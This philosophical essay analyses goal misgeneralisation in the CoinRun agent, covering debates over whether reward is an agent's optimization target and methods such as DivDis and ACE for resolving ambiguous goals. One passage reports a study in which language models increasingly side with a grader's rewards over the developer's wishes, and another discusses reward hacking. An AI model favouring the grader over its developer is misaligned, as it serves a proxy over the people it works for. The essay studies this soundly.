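History-based theories allow physically identical things to have different functions. Their standard test case is Swampman, an exact replica of a person formed by chance when particles collide in a swamp. On these theories, Swampman's heart has no function and his brain states represent nothing, because he has no history of selection. Similarly, the networks trained with $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ are identical, but one could have the function of reaching coins and the other the function of reaching the end, because different events produced their rewards.

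Many philosophers find the verdict on Swampman hard to accept. Some argue that science should classify things by what they can do now, which would put the two networks in the same class. Defenders of history-based functions reply that biologists already classify by history, since a kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney. Even if they are right, this difference in function would not help predict what either network will do.

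### Text and author

Unlike natural selection, a reward function has an author and a written text. The CoinRun code assigns rewards even in levels that nobody has played. No comparable rule is written down for frogs, so a biologist would have to model or build a pond full of pellets to find out how well a frog would do in it.

An author can also write something other than what she meant, as the designer of the finishing tape did. Evolution involves no intentions, so if a trait helps frogs to reproduce, there is nothing else that natural selection was supposed to favour. The intent criterion and the causal criterion therefore can't conflict for the frog.

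Fodor's objection is also weaker for CoinRun because a person designed the reward function. Fodor argued that only a mind or a law could settle what would happen if one of two traits occurred without the other. The designer has a mind, and her code determines what reward an agent would get in a level where the coin had been moved. Someone could therefore accept Fodor's whole argument about evolution and still agree that the reward was for the coin.

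Training itself is more like natural selection than like the woman choosing her zinnias. She picks each plant with a purpose in mind, but the algorithm that adjusts the network has no purpose in mind, even though CoinRun's reward code has an author. Fodor remarks that "selected for" works much like "reinforced", and that in neither case can we infer the cause directly from the effects. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* objects that he draws the wrong conclusions from this analogy, but he is right that the effects alone are not enough to identify the cause.

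## Whether the agent that runs to the end has made an error

An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels received exactly the rewards it would have received if the code had rewarded reaching the end, so it may seem unfair to say the agent makes a mistake when it runs past a displaced coin. A defender of the agent could argue that it makes an error only if it falls short of the aim of its training, which was solely to maximize reward on the training levels. On this view, the agent has made no error relative to its reward, because no policy could have earned more on those levels than one that runs to the end.

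### How far the defence goes

The training algorithm used only observations, actions and rewards from the training levels. But the people who ran it chose a reward function that also applies to other levels, and they may have cared about those levels. So the defender's claim about the aim of training is true of the calculation, but not necessarily of what the people who set it up wanted.

Trained agents still die in a few levels, so some policy could have earned more. But someone defending the agent that runs to the end only has to show that a coin-seeker equally good at avoiding lava and monsters would have earned the same. This is true only if the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, since even rare exceptions would give the coin-seeker a slightly higher expected return.

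The weakest step is the claim that an agent can err only by falling short of what its training aimed at. Suppose a new courier's first hundred parcels all go to Lee in Room 12, and nobody explains whether they are meant for the person or the room. Lee then moves to Room 20, and the courier leaves the next parcel in Room 12. If the sender meant it for Lee, it is in the wrong place and should be moved, even though the courier had no way of knowing and we would not blame them.

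The defence therefore succeeds if "its reward" means the rewards the agent received or the average reward over the training distribution, but fails if it means the reward function, which returns nothing when the character passes a coin halfway along the level and reaches the end. The defender's claims about the training levels don't show that the agent does well in new ones.

### Identical agents, opposite verdicts

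The two engineers who trained with $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ got identical networks. Suppose each network plays a level where the coin has been moved, and the character passes the coin without touching it and reaches the end.

| Standard | Network trained with $R_{\rm coin}$ | Network trained with $R_{\rm end}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards received in training | No error | No error |
| Expected return on the training distribution | No error | No error |
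| Training reward function, applied to the new level | Error | No error |
| Aim of a designer who wanted the coin | Error | Error |
| Aim of a designer who wanted the end | No error | No error |
| The agent's own goal, if that is to move right | No error | No error |

The reward function gives the two networks opposite verdicts. The designer's aim can do so too, if the two engineers wanted different things.

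*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a definition from research on reward hacking that can describe this disagreement formally. A reward function and its proxy are "hackable" if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In ordinary levels, each policy earns the same return under $R_{\rm coin}$ as under $R_{\rm end}$, so no such pair of policies exists. In levels with displaced coins, the end-runner scores higher than the coin-seeker under $R_{\rm end}$ but lower under $R_{\rm coin}$. The definition takes the true reward as given, so it can't determine which of the two that is.

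Many things are right or wrong only in relation to what they are for. If two identical street plans are titled with the names of different towns, only the one that names the right town is accurate. Two identical agents may likewise deserve different verdicts, though one could object that an error should be something in the agent.

### The agent's own goal

We could judge the agent more sympathetically by its own goal, if it has one. We might naturally suppose that its goal is to get reward, because it was trained with reward. It would then fail by its own standard whenever it ran past a coin worth 10.

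Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment, will probably not produce agents that mainly pursue reward. These algorithms include PPO, which Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun. Turner counts an agent as pursuing reward if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

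In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the network was not processing anything about the button, the press does not strengthen a tendency to seek the button.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward, so training need not produce agents that pursue reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In ordinary CoinRun levels, getting reward, touching the coin and reaching the end always go together, so selection alone does not favour any one of them over the others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly observes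 that several proposed motivations for advanced AI systems would all lead to behaviour that training favours.

If Turner is right, maximising reward is a standard that observers apply to the agent, not the agent's own. An agent whose goal is to move right succeeds by its own standard when it runs past the coin. But a network that moves right almost regardless of its input may have no goal at all, in which case it has no standard of its own by which to judge whether it made an error.

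Several alignment researchers replied to Turner's essay. Paul Christiano expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to get more reward by choosing actions that it predicts will bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training would favour choosing actions that way. Turner had suggested that agents might not explore enough to learn to pursue reward. Christiano doubts that this would leave an agent pursuing the task instead, unless the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Ordinary CoinRun levels meet this condition, because the agent receives the reward exactly when it touches the coin. Steve Byrnes would weaken Turner's conclusion to say that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

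The essay *Two notions of a goal* proposes a compromise that distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from a success metric, which shapes those targets during learning. Reward is a success metric but usually not a target state. An agent that is still learning needs the metric, for example to decide whether to explore, but after training stops, it only pursues the target states it has learned. The standard CoinRun test uses a network that no longer learns, so receiving no reward at the end of one level does not change what it does in the next.

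According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, a network that receives its recent rewards as an input can learn to change its behaviour when the rewards stop, even with its weights fixed. The CoinRun networks that Langosco and colleagues trained can't learn to do this because they have no memory and receive only the image as input.

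More capable systems may learn to pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models follow what they believe is rewarded by a grader, meaning whatever scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy read the reverse. If both copies tend to write what their own documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the developer. The documents separate the grader's preferences from the developer's, which usually go together in training, just as moving the coin separates it from the end of the level.

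Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, while their preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. A model that pursues reward in this way can fail by its own standard if it is wrong about what the grader rewards.

The critic in the CoinRun network can be wrong whatever the agent's goal is. It predicts high reward at the end wall with or without a coin there. If the code contains $R_{\rm coin}$ and the coin is elsewhere, no reward arrives at the wall and the prediction is false. In the network trained with $R_{\rm end}$, the same prediction is true. The critic favours the wall while the policy favours moving right, and Langosco and colleagues count this mismatch as another example of goal misgeneralisation.

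### Running right to look for the coin

A coin-seeker has good reason to run right while the coin is out of view, because it uses the end of the level as evidence of where the coin is. Running right alone therefore does not show that an agent has the wrong goal of reaching the end itself.

Suppose a level is 100 steps long, the coin lies at step 50, and the agent can see 8 steps ahead. Both agents run right for the first 42 steps. Then the coin comes into view, and the coin-seeker heads for it while the end-runner carries on. The coin-seeker was wrong to expect the coin at the end, but it corrects its mistake once it sees the coin. Similarly, if the courier passed Lee in the corridor and still took the parcel to Room 12, that would suggest he was delivering to the room rather than to Lee.

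A missed coin is weaker evidence about what the agent is pursuing than a coin it passes in plain view. A coin on a high platform may never appear on the screen, and an agent may avoid a visible coin because monsters are nearby. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the standard agent stayed on the left, away from the monsters, while their agent, trained to pursue the coin, jumped straight to it. Touching the coin ends the episode, so the monsters were no longer a threat once the agent reached it.

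An agent that seeks the coin should turn back if it reaches the end wall and finds no coin there. The standard agent kept jumping against the wall even when the coin was visible behind the agent, while Armstrong and colleagues' agent turned back in the same situation.

An agent that passes a visible coin may not have recognised it. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place might not recognise one elsewhere. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the network does not represent the coin at all, the agent can't be using the end of the level as evidence of where the coin is.

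### Overconfidence

Another possible criticism is that the agent is overconfident, because it runs to the end as though nothing else could be the goal. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) argue in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that when many rules fit the training data almost equally well, the data don't give enough reason to prefer one. A learner's belief should then cover as many of these rules as possible.

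By this standard, an agent that learns from ordinary levels to seek the coin is as overconfident as one that learns to run to the end. Both commit to one of two goals that the rewards support equally, and the coin-seeking agent does better in new levels only because its goal is the one the code rewards.

It is hard to find anything in the network that counts as overconfidence. A prediction that reaching the end brings reward was correct in every ordinary level. The policy's probabilities are about which button to press, so a high probability for "right" need not reflect any belief about the goal.

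Trinh and colleagues tested whether these probabilities could at least indicate when the agent needs help. The agent handed control to an expert trained on levels with displaced coins whenever it was unusually uncertain about which action to take, compared with training. They compared five measures of uncertainty over 1,000 levels, and all five led to more coins than the agent collected alone. But the agent usually called for help at the far right wall, and rarely when it reached the coin. One interpretation is that it became more uncertain only because the episode hadn't ended as usual, after it had passed the coin.

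Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures for the same amount of help. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier, while the expert could still guide the character to the coin. They also tried a program that detects unusual observations. It did about as well as random asking, but the version that used the agent's internal features did not tend to ask for help when the coin appeared.

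### Methods that keep several readings open

A learner can keep more than one reading of its training data, but it needs extra information to find the readings and choose between them. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis. In one of their examples, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis trains two outputs, or "heads", of one network to label these pictures correctly, while pushing them towards different answers on unlabelled pictures that combine animals and backgrounds in other ways. One head may learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert then shows which head to keep.

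The training program minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\rm fit}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\rm reg}(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of head $i$. The term $L_{\rm fit}$ penalises mistakes on the labelled training pictures, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when they are independent. The term $L_{\rm reg}$ discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label, and the numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term. The method aims for independence rather than constant disagreement, because a head that always contradicted the other could do so using the same feature.

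Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of water birds and land birds, with every training bird on its usual background. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy, while a pair of independently trained models reached 34.8 per cent. Using labels to choose the better of the two independent models raised this only to 36.0 per cent, probably because both had learned to rely on the background. With four labelled pictures from the new distribution, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128.

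Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the unwanted cue was unrelated to the right answer in those data, and a similar method called D-BAT worked best when the cue always pointed to the wrong answer. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Choosing the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. If the cue matches the right answer throughout the unlabelled data, neither method can separate the two, so extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not help.

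The ACE algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues used on CoinRun applies a related idea. It recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 levels with displaced coins and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to going right. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at an image representing each candidate and chose the one that showed the intended goal.

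| Agent | Extra information | Test levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crude rightward-moving policy | None | 55.50 per cent |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13 per cent |
| Prudent ACE agent | Play in levels with displaced coins, without rewards | 65.42 per cent |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | The same, and one choice between two images | 71.70 per cent |

The person's choice of image supplied information about the goal that the training rewards lacked. Someone who wanted the character to reach the end could have chosen the other image, and the same method would have trained an agent that runs to the end. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how ACE derived the two candidates, so other researchers can't easily tell how much the result depends on ACE's design.

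Robots can also ask people for missing information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and looks for features that people neglected, which tend to vary widely between demonstrations, while features they attended to vary little. The robot then requests new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot identifies neglected features in the same way and uses them to ask people which behaviours they prefer. In simulations and a study with human users, the robot recovered the true reward faster than with standard methods. If the robot misjudges which features were neglected, its questions will reflect that mistake.

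This diagnosis would probably not reveal the ambiguity in CoinRun. Every successful demonstration in an ordinary level finishes at both the coin and the end of the level. Neither feature varies, so the robot would have no evidence that the demonstrator had neglected either one.

Training can also improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded agents for asking useful questions in database and software tasks. Agents trained on one kind of task also became better at asking in the other. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a harder problem, in which the agent never interacts with an expert during training but must decide when to hand over control in new conditions.

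### When failing to hedge is an error

The argument that an agent that runs to the end should have hedged is strongest when hedging adds little risk. Suppose a learner assigns probability $p$ to the coin being the goal and $1-p$ to the end, and collecting a displaced coin requires a detour with probability $d$ of dying. Ignoring other deaths and discounting, an agent that runs straight to the end without touching the coin earns $10(1-p)$ on average. An agent that touches the coin, and goes on to the end if the episode continues, earns an average of $10(1-d)$ whichever goal is right, so hedging is better whenever $d$ is smaller than $p$. With even odds and a 2 per cent risk of dying, the averages are 5 for running straight to the end and 9.8 for hedging. In ordinary levels, hedging adds no risk, because a single run reaches both the coin and the end.

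The calculation starts with two possible goals and a probability for each, but ordinary CoinRun training provides neither. Many other reward functions fit the rewards equally well, including one that penalises touching a coin anywhere except at the end, and an agent can't hedge against all of them. DivDis and ACE narrow the possibilities with examples in which the features don't occur together. The end-runner had no such examples, so its failure to hedge doesn't mean it failed to use information it had. That failure is still a good reason to use a better training method.

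The verdict is different for a system that has seen displaced coins, can distinguish the two goals and could easily ask a person. If it runs to the end without asking, it has ignored an ambiguity that it could have resolved. Even a designer who wanted it to reach the end could reasonably object, because it reached the right place by luck. Asking matters most when an agent can't satisfy both readings, for example when it has time to reach the yellow gem or the red line in a maze, but not both.

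### Blaming the designer or the level generator

If the agent could not have known better, it may be more reasonable to blame the design of its training. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. largely corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour by varying the coin's position, without changing the reward code or the learning algorithm. This supports the view that the training levels were inadequate.

Training levels can be inadequate without anyone being at fault. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to measure how agents cope with new terrain, and a coin that always lay at the end was good enough for that. Langosco and colleagues kept it there in training to produce the failure and study it. It is more reasonable to blame an engineer who had reason to expect displaced coins in deployment and could easily have added some to the training levels.

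The reward code also affects where the fault lies. Suppose both engineers wanted an agent that collects coins, and their identical networks run past a displaced coin. The engineer who wrote $R_{\rm end}$ rewarded reaching the end instead of collecting the coin, which Langosco and colleagues would class as reward misspecification. The engineer who wrote $R_{\rm coin}$ rewarded the intended event but trained the agent only on levels where the coin was at the end. Changing $R_{\rm end}$ to $R_{\rm coin}$ would not have fixed the first engineer's agent, because both rewards produce the same network from those levels.

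An engineer trained the agent without displaced coins, and a company then deployed it in levels that had them. The failure depends on both decisions, so the engineer and the company can share the blame. The company probably deserves more of the blame if it knew about the new levels and did not tell the engineer, and the engineer probably does if they knew and did nothing. Since either could have prevented the failure, there is no obvious way to divide the blame exactly.

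We can blame the engineer and still say that the agent did badly by the standard of $R_{\rm coin}$. A pupil's answer can be wrong even if the teacher is to blame for choosing poor examples.
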